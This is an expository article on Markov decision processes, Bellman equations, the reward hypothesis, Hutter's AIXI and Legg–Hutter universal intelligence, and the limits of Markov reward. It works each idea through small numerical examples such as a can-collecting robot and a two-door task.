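# States, actions and scalar rewards as a model of general intelligence, and where the model falls short

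## States, actions and rewards

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a series of decisions that affect its surroundings. The agent might be a robot, a chess program, a firm with a stock of spare parts, or a person. At each step the agent is in some state, chooses an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state. Its aim is to collect as much reward as it can over time. The model dates from the 1950s and is the standard setting of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns what to do from the rewards its actions bring. Some of the field's leading researchers propose that the pursuit of a single reward number can represent any goal, or even account for intelligence as a whole.

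### The parts of the model

An MDP has five parts, usually in the order (S, A, P, R, γ).

S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. A state or an action can be almost anything. Examples of actions in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2018) include the voltages on a robot arm's motors and the decision whether to go to graduate school. The chapter's examples of states range from raw sensor readings to being unsure where an object is.

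The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. For each s and a, these probabilities add up to one. The reward function, R: S × A → ℝ, assigns a real number to every pair of a state and an action. If the reward for a pair varies, R(s, a) is its average, because the agent maximises an expected total and only the average affects its choice. The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one.

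The reward function R and the discount factor γ specify the agent's entire purpose. Without R, γ has nothing to discount, and removing both leaves a controlled Markov process, which fully describes what each action can lead to but not what the agent is trying to achieve. The reward is always one number, even when a state is a long list of readings and an action is a long list of settings.

Sutton and Barto illustrate this model with a battery-powered robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. In a simplified version, the battery is either charged or flat, and the robot can search for cans, wait for people to bring it some, or recharge.

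| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| charged | wait | 1 | charged |
| charged | search | 2 | charged or flat, with probability 0.5 each |
| flat | recharge | 0 | charged |

These three rows, with a discount factor of 0.9, are a complete MDP.

### Policy, return and value

A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) that the agent takes action a in state s. The robot must recharge when its battery is flat, but it can wait or search when the battery is charged. It therefore has just two deterministic policies, which are always to wait when charged or always to search when charged.

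What the agent tries to make large is the return, the sum of its rewards from now on with later ones discounted. If rₜ is the reward for the action at step t, then

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + γ³rₜ₊₃ + …

The return depends on chance, so we compare policies by their expected return. The value of a state s under a policy π, written Vπ(s), is the expected return if the agent starts in s and follows π from then on.

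An infinite sum looks awkward to compute. But everything after the first term of Gₜ is just γ times the return from the next step, so that Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁, and taking expectations on both sides gives the Bellman equation:

Vπ(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) Vπ(s′) ]

The value of a state is the reward the agent expects now plus the discounted value it expects from the next state. Each state has one such equation, and for a finite MDP with γ below 1, the equations have exactly one solution.

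For the robot that always waits, the equation for the charged state is V(charged) = 1 + 0.9 × V(charged), so V(charged) = 10. For the robot that always searches there are two equations:

V(charged) = 2 + 0.9 × [0.5 × V(charged) + 0.5 × V(flat)]

V(flat) = 0 + 0.9 × V(charged)

Substituting the second line into the first gives V(charged) = 2 + 0.855 × V(charged), so V(charged) = 2 / 0.145, or about 13.8. The flat state is worth about 12.4. Searching is therefore better than waiting, even though the robot then spends a third of its time flat and idle.

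So far this compares only two policies, and a cleverer one might exist, say one that waits three times and then searches. A second form of the Bellman equation rules this out. Write V⋆(s) for the highest value that any policy can achieve from s. Then

V⋆(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V⋆(s′) ]

If the robot waits once and searches from then on, its expected return is 1 + 0.9 × 13.79, or about 13.4, which is less than 13.8. The values under constant searching therefore satisfy the equation with the maximum, and since its solution is unique, they are the optimal values. No policy does better, even one that depends on earlier events. Once V⋆ is known, the agent needs to look only one step ahead. The action that maximizes the bracketed expression is also the best in the long run, because V⋆ already includes the expected later rewards.

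### What the discount factor does

Without discounting (γ = 1), both of the robot's policies earn an infinite total, so their totals can't be used to rank them. A discount factor below 1 keeps the total finite as long as the rewards are bounded. Murphy (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that discounting also favours quick success. At γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. We can also interpret 1 − γ as the probability that the process ends at the next step. The robot with γ = 0.9 would then last about ten steps on average.

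It is tempting to treat γ as a technical convenience, but it is part of the goal. Suppose waiting paid 1.5 instead of 1. Always waiting would then be worth 15 at γ = 0.9, and the robot should wait. At γ = 0.5 waiting is worth 3 and searching 3.2, and the robot should search. The office, the battery and the rewards are the same in both cases. (With these numbers the switch comes at γ = 2/3.)

Rewards can also be added up without discounting. The plain sum works for tasks that come to a natural end, such as a game. For tasks that go on for ever, one can maximise the average reward per step, which for the original robot is 1 from waiting and 4/3 from searching. The choice can affect whether an agent learns to act quickly. In one of Sutton and Barto's exercises, a maze robot receives +1 when it escapes and 0 at every other step, with no discounting. It shows no improvement after a good deal of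 training, presumably because an escape after a thousand steps scores the same as an escape after ten. A reward of −1 per step, or a discount factor below 1, would make faster escapes score higher.

In a task that never ends, the signs of the rewards also have no meaning by themselves. Adding 5 to every reward in the can-collecting example raises every value by 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50, and the value of searching is still 3.8 higher than that of waiting. In a task that can end, adding a constant to every reward may make the rewards favor the wrong behavior. If the reward per step in the maze rises from −1 to +1, the robot does best by never leaving.

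### The Markov property, and what happens without it

The M in MDP stands for Markov, after the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov. A process has the Markov property if, given the current state and action, earlier events don't affect the probabilities of the next state and reward. This condition can easily fail. For example, if the state includes only a thrown ball's position, it doesn't determine where the ball goes next, but adding the ball's velocity very nearly does.

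Sutton and Barto treat the Markov property as a restriction on the state, not on the process, and this distinction bears on many criticisms of MDPs. If the robot's battery became more likely to fail with each search since the last recharge, "charged" would no longer be a Markov state, but "charged, after four searches" would be. The solution is to add the missing fact to the state. When the agent cannot observe that fact, or nobody knows which facts are missing, there are two standard ways to loosen the model.

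The partially observable MDP, or POMDP, has a Markov state underneath, but the agent receives only an observation whose probabilities depend on that state. Murphy's illustration is a camera image of a door, which could come from many different places in a building, each of which may call for a different action. What the agent can do is hold a belief state, a probability for each possible hidden state given everything it has observed and done, and revise it by Bayes' rule. Say the robot has just searched, so that it is flat with probability 0.5, and has a gauge that is right four times in five. If the gauge reads "flat", the probability rises to 0.8; a second, independent reading of "flat" would bring it to 0.94. (The designer would now also have to specify what happens when a flat robot tries to search, since the robot can no longer tell which actions are open to it.)

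The belief state contains everything in the past that bears on the best choice, so a POMDP can be treated as an MDP whose states are beliefs. But the robot's two physical states then become a continuum of beliefs, one for every probability from 0 to 1, and computing beliefs and the best policy is in general what Murphy calls "wildly intractable". Practitioners mostly use the last few observations instead, or a neural network that keeps a running summary of the past.

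The history-based formulation has no hidden state in it at all. Let the history hₜ = o₁a₁o₂a₂…oₜ be the full sequence of observations and actions so far, with any rewards included among the observations. The environment is then any rule whatever that gives a probability P(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ) for the next observation, and a policy is a rule that picks an action from the history. Nothing here assumes the Markov property. Yet one can always have it, by a short argument:

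1. Define the state at step t as the whole history, sₜ = hₜ.
2. The next state is then the old one with the latest action and observation added at the end, sₜ₊₁ = hₜaₜoₜ₊₁.
3. Its probability, given sₜ and aₜ, is P(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ).
4. All earlier states and actions are already inside sₜ, so mentioning them again changes nothing. The process is Markov.

If the state is the whole history, the agent is never in the same state twice, because the history grows with every step. With two possible observations and two actions, there are about two trillion different histories after twenty steps. The simplest way to learn the value of a state is to average the returns that follow it, but this average converges to the true value only as the number of visits grows without limit, and an agent visits each history at most once. The objection that the real world is not Markov therefore has little force against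 what the formalism can describe, but it is a fairly strong objection to what an agent could learn without some way of treating different histories as alike.

### Where the model came from and why it spread

Both the equation and the name go back to the American mathematician Richard Bellman. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) argued that to plan a long series of decisions, it is enough to have a rule that gives the decision at any stage from the current state of the system. Listing every possible sequence, working out what each one yields and picking the best would require far more information than necessary. This reasoning led to the principle of optimality, which states that whatever the first decision was, the rest of an optimal policy must be optimal for the state that decision produces.

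*A Markovian Decision Process* (Bellman, 1957) applies the idea to a factory machine with several hidden sources of failure. At each stage the owner must decide whether to keep producing, inspect some part or replace it, and the costs include defective items and breakdowns. The state lists, for each source of failure, the number of items made since that source was last inspected, so it already contains the relevant past. The paper uses no discount factor. Bellman instead proved that, under certain conditions, the best achievable total grows in proportion to the number of stages, at a rate that does not depend on the starting state.

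The model spread chiefly because dynamic programming, Bellman's name for this method, solves it. For the robot, we can start by guessing that both states are worth 0. Putting that guess into the right-hand side of the equation for V⋆ gives a better one, 2 for charged and 0 for flat. A second round gives 2.9 and 1.8, and a third gives 4.1 and 2.6. Every round removes at least a tenth of the largest remaining error, and after fifty rounds both values are within 0.1 of the truth. The work in each round depends on the number of states and actions, not on the number of possible futures, which is far larger: fifty successive choices between waiting and searching make more than a quadrillion sequences.

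Reinforcement learning adopted this framework for problems in which the agent does not know P and R beforehand, or has too many states to go through. Sutton and Barto say that an exact solution is rarely of direct use, because it requires accurate knowledge of the environment's dynamics, enough computing power to finish the calculation, and states that have the Markov property. In practice, these conditions seldom all hold. Backgammon meets the first and third, but it has about 10²⁰ states, and they estimated that an exact solution would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of their day. Learning methods instead solve the Bellman equation approximately, with most of the computation devoted to states that the agent often meets. Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon played backgammon with exceptional skill, though Sutton and Barto note that it may have made bad decisions in positions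 that never come up against experts, possibly a large fraction of all positions.

### Two hypotheses about reward

The MDP by itself is a piece of mathematics and makes no claim about minds or goals. Two well-known hypotheses do.

Sutton's reward hypothesis is that we can understand any goal or purpose as the aim of maximising the expected total of a reward signal, which the agent receives as a scalar, or single number. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Precup and colleagues trace this formulation to Sutton in 2004 and Michael Littman in 2017. In 2021, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton proposed the reward-is-enough hypothesis, which is that we can understand intelligence and all its associated abilities as serving the maximisation of reward.

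*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) distinguishes the reward hypothesis from reward-is-enough, which is easily confused with it. The reward hypothesis concerns whether every goal can be expressed as maximising a reward, while reward-is-enough concerns the abilities that an agent gains by pursuing reward, such as perception, language or social skill. Someone could accept that every goal has a reward function but doubt that maximising reward explains how an agent comes to understand speech. Someone could also believe that a simple reward in a rich enough world would produce every known ability, but that certain human goals can't be captured by a single number. In reward-is-enough, reward does mean a single number, although the short statement of the hypothesis omits the word "scalar". *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply to Silver and colleagues, cites their definition of reward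 as "a special scalar observation" and their view that methods with several objectives, or with a special treatment of risk, are solutions to specialised cases.

The reward hypothesis is also less specific than the MDP tuple. It refers to the sum of a signal that the agent receives, but it does not require that signal to be a Markov reward, one that depends only on the latest state and action, and it does not fix a discount factor. If no reward function R: S × A → ℝ can express some goal on a given set of states, that particular MDP is inadequate, but the hypothesis could still hold with a richer state or a different way of summing. The drawbacks of these changes, and the preferences they can never represent, depend on axioms about rational choice.

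### What the tuple takes as given

Nearly everything in (S, A, P, R, γ) describes the agent's surroundings and its task. The agent itself comes in only as a policy, a function from states to actions. The field's emphasis on modelling environments rather than agents is the first of the three implicit assumptions that *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises. Before the mathematics can start, someone has to have supplied the following:

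- The state. A designer has already decided which facts about the world count and how to encode them, a matter that Sutton and Barto regard as "more art than science".
- The action set. The agent picks from a list and cannot add to it.
- The source of reward. Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward outside the agent, even when it happens inside the agent's body, because it defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's power to change at will. Murphy's general diagram has it inside, as a comparison between the agent's internal state and its goal. In both versions R arrives ready-made.
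- The agent's boundary. Whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment, which for a robot includes its own motors and sensors.
- The clock. Time comes in discrete steps, one action to each, and the state does not change while the agent makes up its mind.
- Free computation. A policy is a mathematical function, and the return contains no charge for the time, memory or energy that it takes to find the best one or to carry it out.

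## AIXI, a general agent that maximises reward

AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that doesn't need anyone to choose the states, as an MDP does, or to know the transition probabilities and rewards, as solving an MDP exactly does. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000, and *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) presents it as a definition of the problem that artificial intelligence is trying to solve. AIXI keeps actions, observations and a scalar reward, but uses their whole history in place of a state. It assumes only that a computer program could generate the environment's responses or their probabilities. The "XI" in the name stands for the Greek letter ξ (xi), Hutter's symbol for the agent's beliefs about its environment.

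### The decision rule

In cycle k, the agent takes an action aₖ and receives a percept eₖ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₖ. The sets of possible actions and percepts are finite, each reward lies between 0 and a fixed maximum, and we assume for now that the agent has a known lifetime of m cycles.

Suppose first that the agent knows its environment and that nothing in it is random. The environment is then a program q that reads the actions so far and outputs the percepts. The agent can run q on every possible sequence of m actions and pick the one with the largest total reward.

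Now let the environment be random, with known probabilities μ. A fixed sequence of actions will no longer do, because the best later action may depend on what the agent sees in the meantime. So the agent works backwards. For each history that could lead to the last cycle, it finds the action with the highest expected reward. Knowing what it would do then, it can find the best action for the cycle before, and so on back to the present. If h is the history so far, the rule is

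aₖ = argmax[aₖ] Σ[eₖ] max[aₖ₊₁] Σ[eₖ₊₁] … max[aₘ] Σ[eₘ] (rₖ + … + rₘ) · μ(eₖ … eₘ | h, aₖ … aₘ)

where the brackets show what each operator ranges over. Each maximum is a choice by the agent, and each sum is an average over what the environment may return. This alternation, which computer scientists call expectimax, is the Bellman equation for V⋆ with whole histories as states.

In the third and last case the agent does not know μ. AIXI puts ξ in its place, a mixture of all the programs that could be running:

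ξ(e₁ … eₖ | a₁ … aₖ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), over every program q that outputs e₁ … eₖ when given a₁ … aₖ

Here ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits on some fixed universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The weight 2^(−ℓ(q)) is the probability that fair coin flips fed to this machine would spell out q. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so the mixture favours simpler programs, a form of Occam's razor. Ray Solomonoff used the same idea in the 1960s to predict sequences, and Hutter added actions. Random environments need no separate treatment because, as *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) notes, they are mixtures of deterministic ones.

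AIXI doesn't need a separate mechanism for learning either. When a percept arrives, every program that predicted a different one drops out of the sum, and the rest keep their relative weights.

Two programs illustrate the rule. Suppose an agent has a left and a right button. Under program A, which is 2 bits long, left always gives a reward of 0.5 and right gives nothing. Program B is 4 bits long and differs only in that right gives 1. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/16, so the agent starts with a probability of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. With n cycles remaining, always pressing left earns 0.5n. Pressing right once reveals which program is running, and choosing the better button from then on gives an expected total of 0.8 × 0.5(n − 1) + 0.2 × n, or 0.6n − 0.4. This is larger than 0.5n when n is above 4, so the agent experiments if it has five or more cycles remaining, but not if it has three. *From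 AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) stresses that AIXI has no built-in bonus for novelty and explores only where it expects the knowledge to increase its total reward.

Hutter regards the horizon, the agent's lifetime m, as the only significant arbitrary choice in the model. A designer seldom knows how long an agent will run. Discounting future rewards only replaces m with another arbitrary number, the discount factor γ. The horizon could instead grow with the agent's age, much as people of age k rarely plan more than k years ahead.

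Letting the agent's lifetime m go to infinity can lead to very poor behaviour. Suppose √l consecutive days of work earn the agent l days of holiday, and only holidays carry reward. An agent that lives for 110 days should work for 10 and then rest for 100. The optimal period of work grows with the agent's lifetime, so an agent that lives forever keeps working and never receives any reward.

### A score for any agent

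Hutter and his doctoral student Shane Legg used the same weighting to define a measure of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from an informal definition, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and arrive at

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), over every computable environment μ whose total reward never exceeds 1

V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, whereas the results of a trillion coin flips almost certainly can't be described by a program much shorter than the results themselves. The environment defines the goal by issuing the reward, so two games with the same moves but different rewards count as two environments.

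The cap on total reward keeps the sum of rewards in each environment finite over an endless future without a discount factor. Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid that factor because a definition of intelligence should not have a free parameter. The cap also prevents the most complex environments from dominating every comparison between agents. Without it, an environment of K bits could give a total reward of 4^K and, even after weighting by 2^-K, contribute as much as 2^K to the sum across environments. With the cap, no environment can contribute more than its weight, and Υ lies between 0 and 1.

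The price is that rewards have to fade. A steady reward of 1 per cycle is inadmissible, so the can-collecting robot would fit only after someone had multiplied its discount factor into the rewards and divided them all by 20. (A later objection, that no real number can measure intelligence, belongs with outcomes that no finite amount can offset.)

A toy version with two environments, one of 3 bits and one of 10, shows how the weights act.

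| Environment | Weight | Value for agent 1 | Value for agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 10 bits | 0.00098 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.063 | 0.075 |

Agent 2 ranks higher, although it gets nothing in the second environment, where agent 1 is perfect. Perfection in the 10-bit environment adds less than 0.001 to an agent's score, and agent 1 would need the same lead in about thirteen such environments to make up for the 0.1 it loses in the simple one. For this reason Legg and Hutter give a very low score to Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion. Chess takes many bits to describe, and Deep Blue could do nothing but play it. A crude program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation would score higher. A program that remembers the last two steps would score higher still, since it can learn that a reward comes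 only from alternating between two actions.

Complexity in this formula means length of description, not difficulty. An intricate world that gives full reward whatever the agent does is complex but easy. Agents also score higher on this measure for sensible choices than for lucky ones. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a stranger starts pointing to twenty banknotes in turn, asking "Yes or No?" each time. Each "Yes" wins the note, so by the thirteenth an intelligent player says "Yes" again, and the stranger, who had planned this from the start, shoots. A less intelligent player who had not noticed the pattern might have survived.

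No agent has a higher Υ than AIXI. This is unsurprising, because Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations.

### What the construction establishes

Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, state precisely that no other agent achieves a higher expected reward than AIXI when averaged over all computable environments with the universal weights. Another agent may well do better in any particular environment, as a specialist did in the 10-bit environment in the toy table.

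The guarantee for prediction is much stronger. On any deterministic sequence that a K-bit program can print, the number of errors Solomonoff's method makes is at most a fixed multiple of K. Hutter uses two examples to show that no such bound is possible for agents that choose actions.

In the first example, exactly one of N actions gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. An agent with no prior information may fail N − 1 times before finding the right action. Specifying one action among a million takes about 20 bits, so a predictor would make some multiple of 20 errors, while the agent could make almost a million. This is because the predictor sees the right answer after every mistake, but the agent learns only that the action it tried was wrong.

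The second example has two possible environments. In one, a first action of 1 leads to "heaven", a reward of 1 for ever, and a first action of 0 leads to "hell", a reward of 0 for ever. In the other, 0 leads to heaven and 1 to hell. Whatever an agent does first, it earns nothing in one of the two environments, so no agent can do as well in both as an agent that knows which one it is in.

AIXI shows that maximising scalar reward is a well-defined problem even when the agent has been told nothing about its world, because histories can serve as states and a mixture can replace known probabilities. It does not show whether one number per step can represent any goal, since the reward comes from outside, as it does in an MDP. Legg and Hutter defend scalar reward as flexible because the framework does not restrict what causes the reward, so a trainer can use it to teach an agent almost any task,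 as people train animals with treats.

### Incomputability

No program can compute AIXI's actions. Evaluating ξ exactly requires knowing which of infinitely many programs reproduce the history, but some of them run forever without output, and no general method can identify which ones. An approximation can keep improving indefinitely, but one can never tell how close it is to the exact value. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* therefore calls AIXI more a formal definition than an algorithm.

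Hutter also describes a computable variant, AIXItl, which is at least as good, in a formal sense, as any agent whose program is at most l bits long and runs for at most t steps per cycle. Its computing time is on the order of t × 2^l. Even for 100-bit programs, 2^l is about 10³⁰.

The measure Υ is also incomputable, because it depends on K, which is incomputable. One could estimate it by testing an agent on randomly generated environment programs, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) proposes a practical approximation. Legg reported in *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008) that no method derived from AIXI had entered mainstream use and that the theory had served mainly for mathematical study. In 2026, Genewein and colleagues still find practical algorithms that scale "elusive", and compare the situation with thermodynamics, which doesn't specify how to build a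 modern engine. But they suggest that a language model trained to predict a huge and varied body of text can be viewed as a rough, resource-bounded version of Solomonoff's predictor, to which AIXI would add explicit planning. They describe the arguments for this view as neither complete nor conclusive.

Because AIXI is incomputable, it also falls outside the class of environments it considers, so it cannot model itself as part of its world. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) observes that Bayesian agents typically work well only if the true environment is among their hypotheses.

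### Dependence on the reference machine

A program's length depends on the machine that runs it, but this hardly matters for prediction. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a fixed translation program, so changing the machine alters every complexity, and the number of prediction errors, by at most a constant. Legg and Hutter admitted that the ranking of agents could change with the machine but expected the effect to be minor for capable agents and simple machines.

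A few bits of program length can change how an agent acts and how agents rank. If program B in the button example took 6 bits instead of 4, its starting probability would fall from 1/5 to 1/17, and the agent would try the right button only if more than 16 cycles remained. In the two-environment table, a machine that swapped the lengths would change the scores to about 0.125 and 0.0006, reversing the ranking.

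Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that there is no limit to the damage a bad choice of universal machine can do. For any computable routine, such as a robot's habit of circling one room, they construct an environment ν that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture ξ while the agent keeps to the routine, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first departure. They then choose a universal machine on which ν has a very short program, so that the agent assigns ν a probability of 1/(1 + ε) and everything else ε/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.05, these are about 95% and 5%.

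If we scale rewards so that the best possible future is worth 1, leaving the routine is worth at most 0.048. The agent therefore stays as long as it expects more than 0.05 from staying. While it stays, ν and ξ predict the same percepts, so no experience can lower the 95%. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. The machine behind this prior isn't strange in every respect, since it needs only five extra bits to run the original machine's programs.

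It follows that some versions of AIXI score arbitrarily close to the minimum on Υ when Υ is defined using a different machine. Any computable policy, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the machine is chosen to suit it.

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal, so the result does not distinguish AIXI. For any two policies that behave differently, some computable environment gives the first a reward of 1 forever after they diverge, and the second a reward of 0. An old conjecture held that AIXI would eventually act optimally in any computable environment, but according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a bad choice of prior can prevent this.

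One response is to rule out unnatural machines, but nobody has yet defined a natural one, and requiring a short translation to some trusted machine leaves open whether that machine is natural. Another is to add exploration. An agent called BayesExp approaches the best achievable value on average over time, whichever machine it uses, but to do so it must take actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Worse, an agent can meet this standard by walking into a trap where rewards stay low whatever it does, because any behaviour there counts as optimal. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which seems right and is consistent with Genewein and colleagues' explicit reference to the prior.

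### Deterministic and random versions

Authors also differ over whether an agent may randomise its actions and whether its environment may be random. The second choice doesn't affect AIXI's decisions, because Hutter proved that AIXI takes the same actions whether it uses a mixture of deterministic programs or the corresponding probabilities. In *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander and Pedersen ask whether such choices can affect which of two agents is more intelligent.

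They found Υ too unwieldy for proofs of this kind and instead compared agents by vote, with each environment counting as a vote for the agent that earns more reward in it. An ultrafilter, a device from mathematical logic, determines which sets of environments count as a majority, even when there are infinitely many environments. Moving from one version of the framework to another requires converting each agent of the first version for use in the second, and each environment of the second for use in the first. If the same agent wins in both versions, the conversion is faithful and the vote-based ranking carries over.

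Alexander and Pedersen consider four versions, in which the agent and the environment can each be deterministic or random. All four use whole-number rewards. They report that five of the twelve possible conversions between versions exist and the other seven do not, and that no two versions convert into each other.

A short proof shows that a fully random setting cannot, in general, be converted faithfully into a fully deterministic one. Suppose one agent does better than another in some environment, and a third tosses a biased coin at the start to decide which of them to imitate. Varying the bias gives an infinite series of agents, each with a higher expected reward than the last and all below a fixed ceiling. A faithful conversion would have to turn them into deterministic agents whose totals rise in the same way. But in a deterministic environment with whole-number rewards, every total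 is a whole number, so the totals cannot keep rising for ever below a ceiling.

This argument has limits. It depends on whole-number rewards, and Alexander and Pedersen don't know whether the result holds for fractions. A faithful conversion is sufficient to preserve the ranking, but its absence does not prove that the ranking changes. Three of the seven negative results also seem to need a stricter definition of faithfulness, because their proof compares one agent in two environments, while the current definition compares two agents in one environment. It is still reasonable to ask for precision about which numbers may serve as rewards, which Silver and colleagues, for example, do not specify in their reward-is-enough hypothesis.

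### Finite MDPs as a starting point

If the general problem looks like AIXI's, it is not obvious that theorists should begin with finite MDPs. *How important are MDPs for AGI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers this question for research on artificial general intelligence (AGI).

Dynamic programming saves an agent from evaluating the same stretch of a plan twice. The post's author accepts that this is useful but doubts that it is much of a step towards general intelligence, because a very capable agent would succeed mostly by never considering the great majority of plans. The author would rather take the whole history as the state, as Hutter does, and suppose that the agent approximates expectimax with clever heuristics. In the discussion, the author adds that the problem is the assumption of finitely many states, not the Markov property.

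One respondent defends finite MDPs as a warm-up, because proofs are easier there and some of them extend to continuous state spaces. A program might also learn which features of the history matter and so reduce a large problem to a small MDP. Hutter (2009), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, set out to automate this reduction, which until then had been an art that required considerable effort from designers. Another participant had used MDPs to study instrumental convergence, the tendency of many different goals to call for the same means, and thought that a more general setting would have taken much more time and added little insight.

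The sharpest disagreement is about regret, the gap between the reward an agent collects and what the best policy would have collected. Many theorems in reinforcement learning show that regret grows more slowly than time, so the average loss per step approaches zero. The author considers such guarantees unrealistic for an AGI. No real-world action is fully recoverable, and an agent could be sure of acting optimally only if it asked a perfect teacher before every step, which would make the agent useless. The respondent replies that a weaker kind of bound requires only some actions to be approximately recoverable. The respondent also thinks that any serious algorithm should perform well when every mistake is recoverable, though passing this test is not sufficient.

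Hutter's heaven and hell example shows that finiteness and recoverability are separate issues. Each of its environments is a finite MDP with three states, so finite MDPs can express an irrecoverable action. Theorists rule out such actions by adding an assumption of recoverability to obtain their bounds, and allowing infinitely many states would not bring those actions back. A stronger objection to finite MDPs is that someone has already decided which histories count as the same state, which is much of what a general agent has to work out for itself.

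Researchers have since made progress on irrecoverable actions within MDPs. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell (2025), in *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness*, note that most regret guarantees assume that all errors are recoverable. They drop this assumption and let the agent ask for help. In their setting, any algorithm that avoids catastrophe also achieves regret that grows more slowly than time, in any MDP, including those with irreversible costs. They describe this as the first such guarantee for general MDPs. The agent does need somebody to ask, which supports part of the forum author's objection.

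## A two-state task that rewards on states and actions cannot express

AIXI, like any agent that maximises reward, takes its reward as given. Someone with a goal still has to turn it into numbers, and it is not obvious that suitable numbers always exist. Abel and colleagues study this problem with two characters. Alice has a task she wants done, and Bob is a learning agent who maximises expected discounted reward. Alice knows Bob's environment, a controlled Markov process with finitely many states and actions, a start state and a fixed discount factor. Abel and colleagues ask whether there is always some Markov reward she can give Bob that conveys her task.

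This set-up separates the task from how Alice communicates it. Reward is part of the communication, so the task needs a definition that doesn't mention reward.

### Three kinds of task

One could define a task by its best policy, but that leaves out a good deal. In a small grid with a goal square and a fire, "reach the goal as quickly as possible" does not distinguish a robot that walks into the fire from one that never leaves the start. Abel and colleagues therefore use three richer definitions:

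- A set of acceptable policies. Alice divides the deterministic policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A reward expresses the task if all acceptable policies have the same value from the start state and every other policy has a lower value. In a looser version, the acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each of them beats every unacceptable one.
- An ordering of policies. Alice ranks policies from better to worse, perhaps leaving some pairs unranked, and their values must follow her ranking.
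- An ordering of trajectories. Alice ranks sequences of N states and actions, and their discounted returns must follow her ranking. She could, for instance, favour trajectories that reach the goal safely within thirty steps or a halfway point within twenty.

The main theorem of 2021 is that each of these three kinds of task includes one that, in some environment, no Markov reward can express. A single example with two states and two actions proves all three parts.

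### One door open, one door shut

The task in the example is to take each action in exactly one of the two states. Suppose a robot walks back and forth between the front door and the back door of a house, starting at the front. The state is which door the robot is at. At each door, it can leave the door open (action 1) or shut (action 2). The owner wants one door open and the other shut, and doesn't mind which.

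| Policy | Front door | Back door | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | open | open | no |
| 12 | open | shut | yes |
| 21 | shut | open | yes |
| 22 | shut | shut | no |

The robot alternates between the doors whatever it does, so every policy visits them equally often. Let F be the discounted number of visits to the front door and B the number for the back door. With a discount factor of 0.9, F is 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …, or about 5.26, and B is about 4.74. The values of the four policies are

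V₁₂ = F × R(front, open) + B × R(back, shut)

V₂₁ = F × R(front, shut) + B × R(back, open)

V₁₁ = F × R(front, open) + B × R(back, open)

V₂₂ = F × R(front, shut) + B × R(back, shut)

The first two lines contain the same four terms as the last two, so whatever the rewards are,

V₁₂ + V₂₁ = V₁₁ + V₂₂

Suppose policies 12 and 21 are both optimal, with value v. Then V₁₁ and V₂₂ add up to 2v. Neither can be more than v, so both equal v, and the two unacceptable policies are optimal as well. The looser version fails too, because if both acceptable policies had higher values than both unacceptable ones, the left side of the equation would be larger than the right.

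The other two parts of the theorem follow quickly. A set of acceptable policies is an ordering with only two ranks. The returns of two-step trajectories combine in the same way as the values above.

The equation assumes that the robot's actions don't affect where it goes next, but the conclusion holds without that assumption. Suppose again that 12 and 21 are both optimal, now with arbitrary transition probabilities. If one of them never reaches the second state, changing its action there gives an unacceptable policy with the same value. If both reach it, both actions are optimal in both states, so any combination of them is optimal. Abel and colleagues note that no choice of transition probabilities or discount factor avoids this problem.

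A Markov reward scores each action separately, but the right action at the back door depends on what the robot does at the front door. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* calls this an "entailment" case and traces it to a violated axiom about how preferences carry over time.

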